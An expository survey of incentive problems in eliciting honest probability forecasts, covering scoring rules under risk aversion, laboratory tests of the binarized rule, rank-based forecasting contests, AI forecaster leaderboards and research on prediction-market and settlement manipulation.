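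Of the 40 subjects who earned money from both tasks, 13 (32.5 percent) made a fully confident guess that insured their own move, compared with 12 of the 74 (16.2 percent) who earned money from only one. The difference is borderline significant, with a p-value of 0.058 or 0.048 depending on the test. The questionnaires give stronger evidence: 15 of the 40 explained how to hedge, compared with 2 of the 74. Some subjects saw the hedge but did not use it. They expected other players to hedge by choosing X, so they chose Y to profit from that. Paying for predictions therefore affected play even among people who did not hedge. In another version, the researchers added a guess with a safe payment, and hedging almost disappeared, even though the hedge still offered a better deal. Subjects seem to have taken the first easy way to avoid risk without looking for a better one.

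Armantier and Treich (2013), in *Eliciting beliefs*, also combined theory with an experiment to study how reports change when payments grow, when subjects have a financial stake in the event, and when subjects can take an extra action to hedge. Their theory covers every proper scoring rule and every risk-averse reporter, and they concluded that the distortions are complex enough to cast doubt on reports collected in realistic economic settings. The null result from London is somewhat reassuring for experimenters who ask for a guess at the end of a complicated game, but less so for a client whose forecaster holds shares in the company she is forecasting, because the forecaster probably knows exactly which outcome would lose her money.

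### Paying for one question at random

The random draw that Blanco and colleagues used can also prevent hedging across questions. Suppose a client asks ten questions and will pay for only one, picked at random after all the reports are in. The forecaster's expected utility is then the average of her expected utilities from the ten questions. She never receives two scores together, so a good score on one question can't make up for a bad score on another, and correlation between the questions no longer matters.

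She will still shade each report towards the middle. The draw also cuts the incentive on each question to a tenth. The client can offset this by multiplying the stakes by ten, but that may make the shading worse. The draw also doesn't address outside holdings such as the concert bet.

Even in the laboratory, the draw did not eliminate every choice that looked like hedging. A few subjects in Copenhagen understood the procedure and still guessed that the other player would make the same choice they had. Whatever the other player did, exactly one of the two tasks would then pay off, which gave them a 50 percent chance of winning. A subject with a definite probability for the other player's choice could usually do better, but the strategy makes sense for someone who doubts her own probabilities and prefers known odds.

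### Adjusting for a known utility function

If the client knows the forecaster's utility function, she can choose payments so that their utility, rather than their dollar value, follows a strictly proper rule. Liu and Saona attribute this observation to Fang and colleagues (2010). For example, suppose the forecaster values money by its square root. The client can pay

100[1 − (r − x)²]²

dollars, where x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The square root of this payment is ten times the ordinary Brier payment on a one-dollar stake, so the forecaster maximizes her expected utility by being honest. With a belief of 0.75, she receives $87.89 or $19.14 for an honest report and $56.25 for reporting 0.5.

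The adjustment can do more harm than good if the client misjudges the forecaster's attitude to risk. A risk-neutral forecaster with the same belief would expect $70.70 from an honest report and $75 from reporting 1, so she would claim to be certain.

The client could instead pay an ordinary score and correct the reports later. Offerman and colleagues (2009) ask people to report probabilities that the experimenter already knows, measure how each person distorts them, and use this to correct that person's other reports. This works only if people distort known and unknown probabilities in the same way. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller give a method for estimating a group's average belief from the distribution of risk attitudes in the group, so a client who needs only the average doesn't have to know any individual's risk attitude.

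### Paying in lottery tickets

The client can avoid measuring risk attitudes by offering a single fixed prize and using the score to set the chance of winning it. A forecaster who reports r wins, say, $8 with probability 1 − (1 − r)² if the event happens and 1 − r² if it doesn't. Tanjim Hossain and Ryo Okui published this method, called the binarized scoring rule, in 2013, building on a 1979 idea of Roth and Malouf.

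Whatever the forecaster reports, she ends up with either $8 or nothing. Her overall chance of winning, W(r), has the same formula as her expected Brier payment on a one-dollar stake. Her expected utility is W(r)u(8) + [1 − W(r)]u(0), which can be rearranged as

u(0) + W(r)[u(8) − u(0)]

Her report affects only W(r). If she would rather have $8 than nothing, the difference in brackets is positive, so she wants to maximize W(r). Like the expected Brier payment, W(r) is highest at r = p. The shape of her utility curve between zero and $8 doesn't matter, because she can't receive any amount in between.

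This argument assumes that she correctly combines the uncertainty about the event with the uncertainty of the lottery, cares only about her overall chance of winning, and values the prize equally whether or not the event happens. The last assumption fails for the forecaster with the concert bet, who values the prize more on wet days because she has probably lost her $60. If the client offers her lottery tickets for a $100 prize, her best report is 0.72, which is further from her belief of 0.5 than the 0.61 she would report for cash. With cash, each dollar she shifts to wet days makes the next dollar there less valuable, which limits how far she goes, but the value of an extra ticket does not fall as she collects more. Blanco and colleagues cite a 1995 result by Karni and Safra that truthful elicitation is impossible in theory when the reporter has her own stakes in the event.

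### Testing the binarized rule

In early experiments, including Hossain and Okui's own, the binarized rule outperformed the quadratic rule paid in money, and many experimenters adopted it. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, noted that this did not prove that subjects were telling the truth. They tested for truthfulness by asking a question whose correct answer was on the screen. In each of ten rounds, students at the University of Pittsburgh saw the chance that a computer would choose a red urn rather than a blue one, which was 20, 30, 50, 70 or 80 percent. They then reported that chance under the binarized rule, with an $8 prize.

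About 60 students took part in each version of the experiment. All were told that the most accurate guess would give them the best chance of winning, but the versions differed in what else students learned. With full information, the screen showed the chances of winning under each urn for any report a student considered. A second group also had a calculator that combined the two chances into one. A third group read a description of the lottery without numbers, and a fourth received no details. The table gives the percentage of reports that differed from the stated chance.

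| Information about the incentives | All rounds | Stated chance of 50% | Other stated chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full information | 41.5 | 24.6 | 52.8 |
| Full information and calculator | 32.5 | 21.6 | 39.8 |
| Description without numbers | 24.5 | 19.6 | 27.8 |
| No details | 21.7 | 23.7 | 20.3 |

Students who could see the incentives gave nearly twice as many false reports as students who couldn't. The false reports differed from the stated chance by about 17 percentage points on average, so most were not misclicks. When the stated chance was not 50 percent, students who could see the incentives moved their reports towards 50 percent more often (28 percent of reports) than towards the nearer extreme (17 percent). For students who couldn't see them, the figures were 6 and 11 percent. Another group began with no details but saw their chances of winning after each round. Their rate of false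 reports rose from 22 percent in the first two rounds to 34 percent in the last two.

A better chance of winning if the less likely urn came up may have tempted students to report closer to 50 percent. A student who knows that the chance of red is 80 percent and reports 70 raises her chance of winning from 36 to 51 percent if the urn is blue, and lowers it from 96 to 91 percent if it is red. Her overall chance falls only from 84 to 83 percent. Such a small loss gives her little reason to avoid the misreport, but it doesn't explain why students preferred the middle. Risk aversion is not a good explanation either, because the lottery should have made it irrelevant, and students' measured risk attitudes did not predict their false reports. Danz and colleagues estimate that for stated chances other than 50 percent, confusion about the task accounts for 38 percent of the false reports and failure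 to combine the two lotteries for about 25 percent. They attribute the remaining 37 percent to something else about the incentives, perhaps a wish to have a decent chance of winning whichever urn came up. One student wrote that reporting 50 percent guaranteed a 75 percent chance of the prize.

To check whether the incentives were the problem, the researchers showed 162 other participants the same pairs of lotteries without asking for their beliefs. Most did not choose the pair with the best overall chance of winning, and they again tended to choose pairs with more equal chances. Information also raised the rate of false reports under the quadratic rule, from 25.6 to 39.2 percent when the stated chance was not 50 percent. That test was online, so its rates are not directly comparable with those in the table.

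Misreports of this size can change the conclusion of a study. Danz and colleagues repeated an experiment on gender and competition in which participants estimated how likely they were to come first in a group of four. When participants were not given details of the incentives, men rated their chances 15 points higher than women with the same performance did, which agreed with the original finding that men were more confident. When participants were given full details, the gap shrank to a statistically insignificant four points. An experimenter who had only run the version with full details would have concluded that confidence did not help explain why men entered more tournaments.

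*Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* reanalysed the original Pittsburgh data and confirmed the bias towards the middle. It supports the statistical analysis but adds no new participants. In *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon (2026) compared the binarized rule with asking people for their beliefs with no reward for accuracy. The binarized rule took participants more time and effort and led to larger errors, even among people who were good with probabilities.

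The study also tested a version of the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak mechanism, which draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is below the participant's report, she wins the prize only if the event happens. Otherwise, she wins with a probability equal to the number. This method also did worse than asking without a reward, though by a smaller margin, and participants with better numerical skills made fewer errors.

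These results make a strong case against showing participants a table of winning chances and relying on the rule's mathematics to keep them honest, but they don't show that clients can do without incentives. Participants who report the chance of drawing a red urn can gain from lying only through the payment rule. A division head who wants her product funded has an outside reason to lie, and an unpaid question gives her no reason to resist lying. Hiding the details of the payment rule has a similar weakness, because professional forecasters will eventually work out how the client pays them.

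### Rules that work for every degree of risk aversion

If the client pays fixed amounts of money and doesn't know how risk-averse the forecaster is, she can learn very little. Liu and Saona looked for rules under which honesty is a best report for exponential utility at every positive value of a. They proved that, for reports strictly between 0 and 1, only two types of rule qualify. The payment can ignore the report entirely, or it can be a fixed higher amount when the outcome that the forecaster called more likely occurs and a fixed lower amount when it doesn't. (Reports of exactly 0 or 1 allow slightly more freedom.)

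The proof starts with an extremely cautious forecaster. As a grows without limit, she judges each report by its lowest possible payment. If one report had a higher minimum than the others, she would choose it whatever she believed, so every report must have the same minimum. If two reports both pay this minimum when the answer is no, they must also pay the same amount when the answer is yes, or everyone would choose the more generous one. The same is true of reports that pay the minimum when the answer is yes, so the client can offer at most two different pairs of payments. With two pairs, the extremely cautious forecaster chooses the one that pays the minimum in the less likely case, so she switches between them at a belief of 0.5. The two pairs must be equally attractive at that belief, so their higher payments must be equal too.

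When the higher payment is one dollar and the lower is zero, this is the V-shaped rule from the previous section with its tip at 0.5. It can still reward research. In one of Liu and Saona's examples, a signal would move the forecaster's probability from 0.5 to either 0.25 or 0.75. The signal is worth 25 cents to a risk-neutral forecaster and about 26 cents to a moderately risk-averse one, though its value falls towards zero as risk aversion becomes extreme. But the client learns only which outcome the forecaster thinks is more likely.

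This limit does not apply to lottery tickets, because chance still decides the payment after the report and the outcome are known. Liu and Saona cite a 2011 result by Lambert that random draws over fixed prizes can elicit exact probabilities from people with a wide range of risk attitudes. Because the Pittsburgh students handled such lotteries badly, Danz and colleagues suggest asking for less precise answers so that the incentives can be simpler and stronger. An experimenter could ask which outcome is more likely, or whether a probability is above a cutoff that matters, such as 30 percent.

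With fixed money payments, a forecaster will honestly report which outcome she thinks is more likely, whatever her level of risk aversion, but risk aversion can distort her answer about whether her belief is above a cutoff. To find out whether her belief is above 0.3, a client could let her choose between $70 if the event happens and $30 if it doesn't. A risk-neutral forecaster would switch from the $30 bet to the $70 bet at a belief of 0.3. The cautious forecaster with a = 0.023 would switch only at 0.38.

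## Contests that reward rank

Risk aversion draws reports towards the middle, but a contest with a single prize usually pushes them towards 0 and 1. Most organisations that collect forecasts rank the forecasters and give money, a title or a job offer to those at the top, instead of paying each forecaster her score. The scores may come from a strictly proper rule, but a contestant who wants the prize cares only about her chance of finishing first.

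*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two forecasters who put the chance of an event, such as rain, at 0.8 and 0.9. The one with the better Brier score wins a prize. If both report honestly, the first forecaster wins only if it stays dry, which she thinks has a 20 percent chance. If she reports 0.91 instead, she wins whenever it rains, which quadruples her chance of the prize. Under a one-dollar Brier payment, the same misreport would cost her 1.2 cents in expectation. Her rival now has a reason to report more than 0.91, and the reports stop rising only when both forecasters claim certainty and share the prize or toss a coin for it.

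She can ignore the terrible score she will get on a dry day, because losing by a lot is no worse for her than losing by a little. Spreading out her possible scores therefore helps her whenever it makes a winning score more likely, even if it lowers her average score. In 2007, Lichtendahl and Winkler analysed this kind of game with two forecasters who each wanted some mixture of a proper score and a bonus for beating the other. They found that forecasters who care about rank typically report more extreme probabilities than they believe.

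With more contestants, an honest forecaster may have no chance of winning. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which an event's true probability is 0.5, and Alice reports 0.5, Bob 0.9 and Charlie 0.1. Bob wins if the event happens, and Charlie wins if it doesn't. Alice is the best forecaster of the three, but she can win only by reporting a more extreme probability, such as 0 or 1.

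Some contestants do choose their forecasts to improve their chance of a high rank. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest on the data-science site Kaggle to predict a college basketball tournament. Witkowski and colleagues recount that he later said he had modelled his competitors' likely entries as well as the games, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five places, which carried prizes.

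### More questions

Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) prove in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* that honesty is not always the best strategy in a long contest. Organisers often assume that it is, because luck averages out over many questions. In the paper's counterexample, one forecaster knows the bias of every coin in a long series, while her rivals know nothing about the biases and believe each coin has a 0.5 probability of landing heads.

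Suppose each of 100 coins has a 0.6 chance of landing on the side she favours. If her rivals all report 0.5 and she honestly reports 0.6, she beats them only if more than 55 coins land her way, which happens about 82 percent of the time. If she reports 0.51, she needs only 51 coins, and her chance rises to about 97 percent. Reporting 0.51 lowers her expected score, but she is still ahead on average, so less spread helps her. Monroe and colleagues compare her to a sports team that slows the game down to protect a lead, while the team behind tries long shots.

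Monroe and colleagues prove that contestants in this setting cannot all be nearly honest in equilibrium, however many questions there are. But misreporting gains a forecaster less as the number of questions grows. With 1,000 coins, the honest report of 0.6 wins more than 99.9 percent of the time, so shading it can add almost nothing. They also show that two contestants will be roughly honest if both think they can win and are unsure enough about each other's reports and the outcomes. These conditions are more likely to hold in a contest of moderate length, because in a very long one the weaker forecaster stops expecting to have a chance.

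### Many questions, one event

Correlation between questions does not affect a risk-neutral forecaster who is paid her total score, but it can affect who wins a contest. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) illustrates this with a hidden fair coin. If it lands heads, every coin in a later series has a two-thirds chance of heads, and if it lands tails, a one-third chance. Nobody sees the hidden coin before forecasting, so the honest report for each later flip is 0.5. Three contestants report 0.5, 2/3 and 1/3 respectively for every flip, and the one with the best total log score wins.

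With 100 flips, the honest contestant wins only if between 42 and 58 land heads. If the flips were independent tosses of a fair coin, she would win about 91 percent of the time. With the hidden coin, she wins about 4 percent of the time, and her two rivals split the rest. Yet she has the highest expected score in both cases. A contestant who reports 2/3 on every flip is in effect making one large bet on the hidden coin. Adding more flips makes it more likely that this bet will decide the contest.

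Real questions often share a cause. Paleka and colleagues imagine a forecaster in September 2024 answering questions about American politics and economics in 2025. An honest forecaster would average her predictions across the two possible winners of the presidential election. To come first, she should pick one candidate and answer every question as if that candidate had already won. The winner of a 2022 forecasting contest said he had structured his answers to maximize his chance of winning. He estimated that chance by dividing the probability that his predictions were accurate by the number of competitors making similar ones, so he had a reason to avoid popular positions even when he agreed with them.

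### Three forecasting sites

*Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) examined the incentives on Good Judgment Open, CSET-Foretell and Metaculus. Metaculus tournaments paid prizes to the top few forecasters, and Good Judgment drew its "superforecasters" from the top 2 percent on Good Judgment Open.

To measure the effect of such prizes, they simulated a tournament with five questions about continuous quantities. A perfect forecaster, who knew the true distribution for each question, competed against 30 less accurate players. When she reported honestly, she finished in the top three 13.46 percent of the time, not much better than the roughly 10 percent expected if all the players were equally skilled. Distorting her forecast on one question raised this to 16.2 percent, and distorting two raised it to 17.3 percent. These gains are probably slightly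 overstated, because they come from the best of many distortions tried, each with a sampling error of about half a percentage point. Distorting a single question helped much less once a tournament had about ten questions.

Another simulation used ten yes-or-no questions. The players most likely to reach the top five were skilled forecasters who took the answer they had put closest to 50 percent and moved it to 0 or 100 percent at random. Equally skilled players who reported honestly did worse than unskilled ones.

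Good Judgment Open and CSET-Foretell also had a problem that had nothing to do with prizes. Their rule averaged a forecaster's daily Brier scores over the days a question was open, which is not proper when the event itself can close the question. Suppose an event has a 10 percent chance of happening in the next two weeks. If it doesn't happen by then, it never will, and the question stays open for the rest of the year. If the event happens, the early forecasts make up the whole average. If it doesn't, they make up only 2/52 of it, and the remaining weeks are easy. A forecaster who reports r for the first two weeks and 0 afterwards has an expected penalty of

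0.1(1 − r)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × r²

This is lowest at r = 0.74, more than seven times her belief. Sempere and Lawsen also give a case in which a forecaster who believes 1 percent should report 99.86 percent, but their formula gives about 88 percent. The fix is to weight each question by the share of its scheduled time that had passed when it closed, as Metaculus already did. Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it had known about the flaw since an earlier government-funded tournament, where other participants had voted against correcting it. It also said that its professional forecasters used a platform with a proper scoring rule.

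Averaging scores also rewards forecasters for skipping hard questions. A forecaster with an average Brier score of 0.16 should expect any question whose true probability is between 0.2 and 0.8 to worsen that average, even if she knows the probability exactly.

Ranking also gives forecasters a reason to withhold information, because sharing it helps their rivals. Sempere and Lawsen found that eight of the ten leading forecasters on Metaculus commented on 16 percent or fewer of the questions they answered. One of the top ten said he had commented less over time, especially in tournaments with cash prizes, after realizing that sharing was against his interest. A proper scoring rule does not prevent this, since a forecaster can report her true probability and still hide the evidence behind it.

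Metaculus changed its prize rule in early 2024, as Sylvain announced in *Introducing Simpler, Fairer Tournament Scores*. The new rule ranked forecasters by the sum of their Peer scores, which compare each forecaster with the others on the same question. It gave everyone with a positive total a share of the prize money proportional to the square of that total. In a companion post, *New Tournament Scoring*, Sylvain applied the old and new rules to past tournaments and found that the best forecaster's average share would fall from 41 to 21 percent, while the top ten's combined share would rise from 61 to 73 percent.

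The new rule makes small differences in rank less important, but it can still reward gambling because prize money depends on the square of a forecaster's total. Sylvain correctly advises that forecasters maximize their total by always predicting their honest belief, but this may not maximize their expected prize. A forecaster who is sure of a total of 300 has a square of 90,000. If she gambles on an equal chance of 0 or 560, her expected total falls to 280, but her expected square rises to 156,800. As long as her share of the pool is small, she expects more money from the gamble. Metaculus considered making prizes proportional to the total itself, which would have weakened this incentive, but decided that this would spread the money too thinly. It is unclear whether Good Judgment Open has corrected its averaging rule.

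### A lottery on every question

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can give strict incentives for honesty if the reports and outcomes fully determine the winner. Such a contest has finitely many possible results, but a forecaster has infinitely many possible reports, so some dishonest reports must give her the same chance of winning as the truth. They solve this by adding chance, in a mechanism called Independent-Event Lotteries Forecasting (I-ELF).

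After each event, the organiser gives every forecaster a strictly proper score between 0 and 1, such as the one-dollar Brier payment. The organiser then holds a lottery for one point, in which each of the n forecasters wins with probability

1/n + (1/n)(her score − the average score of the others)

These probabilities are never negative and always add up to 1. When all the events are over, the forecaster with the most points wins the prize, and the organiser breaks ties at random.

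If the event happens, Alice, Bob and Charlie receive Brier payments of 0.75, 0.99 and 0.19, which give them chances of about 39, 51 and 11 percent of winning the point. If it doesn't happen, Bob and Charlie swap chances and Alice keeps hers. Had Alice reported 1, her chance would have been 47 percent if the event happened and 14 percent if it didn't, an average of about 30 percent. She therefore does best by being honest, and her overall chance is better than either rival's.

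The method works because Alice's report changes only her own score and not the others' average, though that average may depend on the outcome. Dividing each score by the sum of all the scores would also produce probabilities, but the sum differs between outcomes and would bias her report towards the less likely outcome. As with the binarized scoring rule, risk aversion doesn't matter. The scores must be bounded, which rules out the log score.

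With several events, honesty is strictly optimal only if the forecaster believes that the events are independent and that nothing about one, including her rivals' reports on it, is informative about another. A point helps her only if it changes who wins overall. If the events are linked, an event such as rain may be unusually likely in the cases where a point would be decisive, and she should then report its probability in those cases rather than her overall belief. The organiser can avoid this by picking one event at random and giving the prize to the winner of its lottery. Honest reporting is then optimal however the events are correlated, but no forecaster in a field of n can win with a probability above 2/n, so even a perfect forecaster in a field of 100 has at most a 2 percent chance.

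When events are independent, I-ELF's probability of picking the best forecaster approaches 1 as the number of events grows, but it needs a great many events. Suppose one forecaster is always certain and right, and 99 others are always certain and wrong. After 100 events, the accurate forecaster has two points on average, and at least one of the others probably has four or more. Frongillo and colleagues show that the number of events needed grows in proportion to n log n, where n is the number of forecasters. With 100 forecasters, about 440,000 events guarantee a 95 percent chance of picking one whose average squared error is within 0.1 of the best. If everyone reported honestly, choosing the top scorer would give the same guarantee with about 1,500 events.

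A contest can use fewer events if it accepts reports that are only approximately honest. The organiser adds up each forecaster's scores, multiplies the total by a small number, and makes her chance of winning proportional to the exponential of the result. No single forecast changes that chance by much, so it rises almost linearly with the score on each event, and forecasters never gain by reporting something far from their beliefs. The number of events needed then grows only with log n, where n is the number of forecasters. *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (Frongillo, Lladser and colleagues, 2023) extends this guarantee of approximate honesty to events that are each strongly linked to a limited number of others. The number of events needed grows with the square of the number linked together, so a contest whose events come in blocks of five needs 25 times as many.

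Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOMAC*, knew of no significant competition that had used either method, and blamed the randomness. Their alternative has no lottery and scores each forecaster against a combination of the other contestants' predictions, weighted by how well they fitted past outcomes, rather than against the outcome. Someone who said 0.06 therefore loses little if an event with a true probability of 0.05 happens. On real forecasting data, these scores predicted later performance better than ordinary scores did. But the proof that honesty is an equilibrium applies only to an idealised contest that scores forecasters against the true probabilities, not to WOMAC itself.

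### Leaderboards of AI forecasters

Developers compare AI forecasters on leaderboards, and the top model attracts the users. Paleka and colleagues point out that this can reward the same large bets as a contest between people. This can happen without any model planning it, because if developers enter many models with different biases, one that happens to be overconfident in the direction events took is likely to come first. Its score will then overstate its ability. In 2025, Paleka and colleagues were unsure whether language models were making such bets, because the models' answers to related questions were not very consistent.

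*Foresight Arena* (2026) introduces a benchmark of the same name that records AI agents' predictions on a blockchain. The paper calls the benchmark incentive compatible because its scores are proper, and a direct test of forecasting ability "rather than risk appetite". That is true for a developer who wants the highest expected score, but one who wants first place can still benefit from taking risks. The same is true in the contest described in Astral Codex Ten's *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026*, which welcomes bots. The contest ranks entrants and divides $10,000 using a single January snapshot of their forecasts, so a bot can bet on one political or technological development across many of its answers.

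Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters on several separate periods, each with its own starting date, so that an event such as the 2024 election is unknown in only one of them. A model that relies on large bets is unlikely to win in every period. Statistical corrections within a single period are less useful. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026), which covers language model leaderboards in general, estimates how much luck inflates the top scores by repeatedly resampling the tasks and ranking the models again. This can detect luck that varies from task to task, but not a lucky bet that all the tasks share. If the hidden coin landed heads, the contestant who always said 2/3 would still win nearly every resampled contest.

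## Traders who can move the outcome or its settlement

Traders in a prediction market can sometimes influence the event they bet on, or the record that decides who gets the money, whereas a contestant who exaggerates a rain forecast to win a prize can't influence whether it rains.

A prediction market lets people trade contracts that pay one dollar if an event happens, so the price can serve as a forecast of its probability. The economist Robin Hanson designed a version based directly on a scoring rule. The operator posts a starting probability, anyone may replace the current number with her own, and each trader eventually receives the score of her report minus the score of the report she replaced. With the $100 Brier payment, a trader who moves the number from 0.5 to 0.7 gains $16 if the event happens and loses $24 if it doesn't. This is equivalent to buying 40 one-dollar tickets at prices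 between 50 and 70 cents in the ticket shop described earlier. She can't change the score she replaces, so if she trades only once, her best report is still her belief. If that is 0.7, she expects to make $4. The scores in between cancel out, so the operator pays only the last score minus the first. On exchanges such as Polymarket and Kalshi, people trade with one another instead, but a risk-neutral trader still has a reason to buy when the price is below her belief and sell when it is above.

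A trader can abuse such a market by trading against her own belief to mislead people who rely on the price. She can also buy contracts and then either cause the event or corrupt the sensor reading, news report or vote that settles them. Distorting the price normally loses her money on the contracts, so she needs some outside reason to do it, but changing the event or its record can be profitable through the contracts alone. If she holds 10,000 contracts that each pay $1 and raises the chance of a payout by ten percentage points, she gains $1,000 on average.

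### Distorting the price

A politician's supporter who wants the campaign to look strong might pay 80 cents for contracts worth 60. Traders who know what the contracts are worth can sell to her at an expected profit of 20 cents per contract, and those sales push the price back down.

Hanson, Oprea and Porter tested price manipulation in laboratory markets in 2006 by giving some traders a reason to want a higher price. These traders bid more, but the others expected this and changed the prices they would accept, so the market remained as accurate as before. In a 2008 study of real election markets, Rhode and Strumpf placed large, uninformed bets in a market on the 2000 US presidential election and examined suspected attacks on other markets. Prices moved but soon returned to roughly their earlier levels.

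Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy*, argue that manipulators can even make a market more accurate. In their model, the manipulator wants the price to be near some target, and the other traders know her target only on average. They allow for the average bias, so it has no effect on the price. The rest is unpredictable noise, which raises the profits of traders with real information. In *Rah Price Manipulators* on Overcoming Bias, Hanson concludes that rich interests with legislative agendas would be good for a market in climate futures.

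Hanson and Oprea adapted a standard model by Albert Kyle, in which one trader already has private information. In Kyle's basic version, doubling the noise doubles the size of her trades and her expected profit but does not change the price's accuracy. Manipulation therefore improves the forecast only if larger profits lead traders to learn more or attract people who know more.

Other traders may not counter a manipulator in time, or have enough money to outbid them. *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) presents laboratory evidence that determined, well-funded manipulators can make prices uninformative and mislead people who rely on them. In the experiment in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets* (Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, 2021), participants acting as managers made too little use of prices when manipulators were present, and suspicion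 of manipulation alone led to worse decisions.

Still, a trader who sells an overpriced contract in these markets can protect herself by holding her position until the truth comes out, because the manipulator can't change what the contract then pays.

### Rewarding forecasters who can cause harm

If a company runs an internal market on whether a product will ship on time, employees who bet against an on-time launch have a reason to delay it. In *Prediction Mechanisms That Do Not Incentivize Undesirable Actions* (2009), Shi, Conitzer and Guo studied how to avoid this. For a yes/no question, their condition amounts to requiring that, whatever the forecaster reports, she earn at least as much if the client's preferred outcome occurs as if it doesn't.

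The one-dollar Brier payment violates this condition. An engineer who reports a 0.3 chance that the product ships on time earns 51 cents if it does and 91 cents if it doesn't. If she instead believes the chance is 0.5, she expects 75 cents from an honest report. But if she can secretly delay the launch, she can report 0 and collect the full dollar. Both reports are honest, because she reports 0 knowing the product will be late. Strict propriety rewards her for accurately predicting the delay she has planned, but doesn't discourage her from causing it.

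On the chart of tangent lines, the horizontal axis is now the probability p of the outcome the client wants, and the height of the curve G is what an honest forecaster expects to earn. If G never slopes downward, she can't gain by making that outcome less likely. The Brier curve, 1 − p + p², slopes downward to the left of 0.5. The client can fix this by paying an extra dollar whenever the product ships on time. This bonus doesn't depend on the report, so honest reporting is still best, and the curve becomes 1 + p², which never falls. The saboteur still gets her dollar, but an honest engineer who believes the probability is 0.5 now expects $1.25.

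The requirement is much harder to satisfy with three or more outcomes. If the forecaster might shift probability between any of them, her expected payment can depend only on the client's expected benefit, because otherwise she could sometimes earn more by making a change that hurts the client. The client can therefore learn the expected benefit from her report, but not the probability of each outcome.

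Shi and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the cost of protection also grows in proportion to the number of forecasters, because each person who might cause harm needs her own stake in the good outcome. In Hanson's market, by contrast, the operator's largest possible loss doesn't depend on how many people trade. An ordinary exchange cannot meet the condition at all, because every contract has a buyer and a seller, and one of them profits if the outcome is bad. For many contracts, the exchange also couldn't say which outcome is bad.

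### Five-minute bets on Bitcoin

On 12 February 2026, Polymarket launched a contract on whether Bitcoin's price would be at least as high at the end of a five-minute period as at the start. A new contract opens every five minutes, day and night. Until August, each one settled on a single closing price from Chainlink, a service that combines prices from many exchanges. Anyone holding the contract could try to move that price by trading Bitcoin.

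Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, used Polymarket's launch of five-minute, fifteen-minute and four-hour Bitcoin contracts as a natural experiment. They studied trading on Binance, the largest Bitcoin exchange by volume, whose price usually stays within a few hundredths of a percent of Chainlink's. Their baseline was July to early October 2025, before the contracts launched. After the five-minute contracts launched, the imbalance between buying and selling in the last ten seconds of a cycle rose by about 50 percent relative to the rest of the cycle.

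The increase was largest in cycles where it could affect the payout. In the roughly 6 percent of cycles where the contract traded between 40 and 60 cents ten seconds before the close, the increase was about 3.9 times as large as in the others. About a quarter of the late price movement in these cycles reversed within ten seconds, compared with a tenth in the others and none before the launch. If the orders had reflected news about Bitcoin, the price should have stayed where they moved it.

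Dai and colleagues then picked out the cycles most likely to contain a deliberate push. They divided the imbalance in the last ten seconds by the typical ten-second imbalance earlier in the same cycle, and labelled the tenth of cycles with the highest ratios as manipulated. In these 1,613 cycles, the final imbalance was at least 16 times the typical one. The selection used neither the contract's price nor its outcome. The table shows how often the less likely side won, with and without a push in its favour, before and after Polymarket changed its settlement rule.

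| Price of the likelier side | Push for the other side, Feb–Apr | Ordinary cycles, Feb–Apr | Push for the other side, Aug–Oct | Ordinary cycles, Aug–Oct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60 cents | 65.4% | 41.4% | 23.5% | 46.3% |
| 60–70 cents | 68.3% | 29.1% | 16.0% | 32.9% |
| 70–80 cents | 54.3% | 17.7% | 22.5% | 24.4% |
| 80–90 cents | 54.4% | 8.7% | 12.0% | 13.2% |
| 90 cents or more | 34.2% | 1.0% | 2.5% | 2.0% |

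In the spring, a push overturned about a third of the bets that traders had treated as nearly certain. (The spring prices are from ten seconds before the close, and the autumn prices are from sixty seconds before it.) The contrast with 1 percent doesn't prove intent, because any unusually large late order could overturn a result, and the ordinary cycles are defined to exclude such orders. Better evidence of intent is that these orders appeared when the contract was introduced, were largest where they could change the payout, and had a partly temporary effect on the price.

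In the median cycle, about 105,000 one-dollar contracts changed hands, while $3.15 million of Bitcoin traded on Binance. Moving the larger market to win in the smaller one can still be profitable, because a manipulator can resell the Bitcoin she buys. If she buys $1 million of it at prices that average 0.05 percent too high and then sells it at the normal price, she loses about $500 plus fees. The suspicious cycles tended to fall at night and on weekends, when an order of the same size moves the price further.

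### Who made money

Every Polymarket trade appears on a public blockchain, so Dai and colleagues could calculate the profit of each account, or wallet. They labelled a wallet a manipulator if it traded in at least five of the manipulated cycles and made at least $2,000 in them overall. Of roughly 243,000 wallets, 821 met both criteria. Those wallets made $8.2 million in the manipulated cycles and about $90,000 in all the others. Retail traders lost $7.6 million in the manipulated cycles, and professional market makers, who continuously offer to buy and sell, lost $0.6 million.

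Dai and colleagues acknowledge that this method infers manipulation from profits and that a trader could qualify through luck or unrelated information. This is a serious limitation because gains and losses in each cycle add up to zero, so removing the biggest winners from the public makes everyone left look worse. Traders who were merely lucky would also tend to have ordinary results in the other cycles. The blockchain doesn't show who traded on Binance, so nobody can match these wallets to the pushes or subtract what the pushes cost. The $8.2 million is therefore much less certain than the jump in late orders.

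The late orders could also be innocent hedging. A market maker who has sold many "up" contracts will lose money if Bitcoin rises, and can protect herself by buying Bitcoin. Dai and colleagues reject this explanation partly because the value of a contract that is almost certain to pay barely responds to the Bitcoin price, so its seller has little to hedge. This argument is strong for a contract at 99 cents but weaker for one at 90. If the remaining movement in Bitcoin follows a bell curve, a contract at 90 cents is 44 percent as sensitive to the price as one at 50 cents, while a contract at 99 cents is 7 percent as sensitive.

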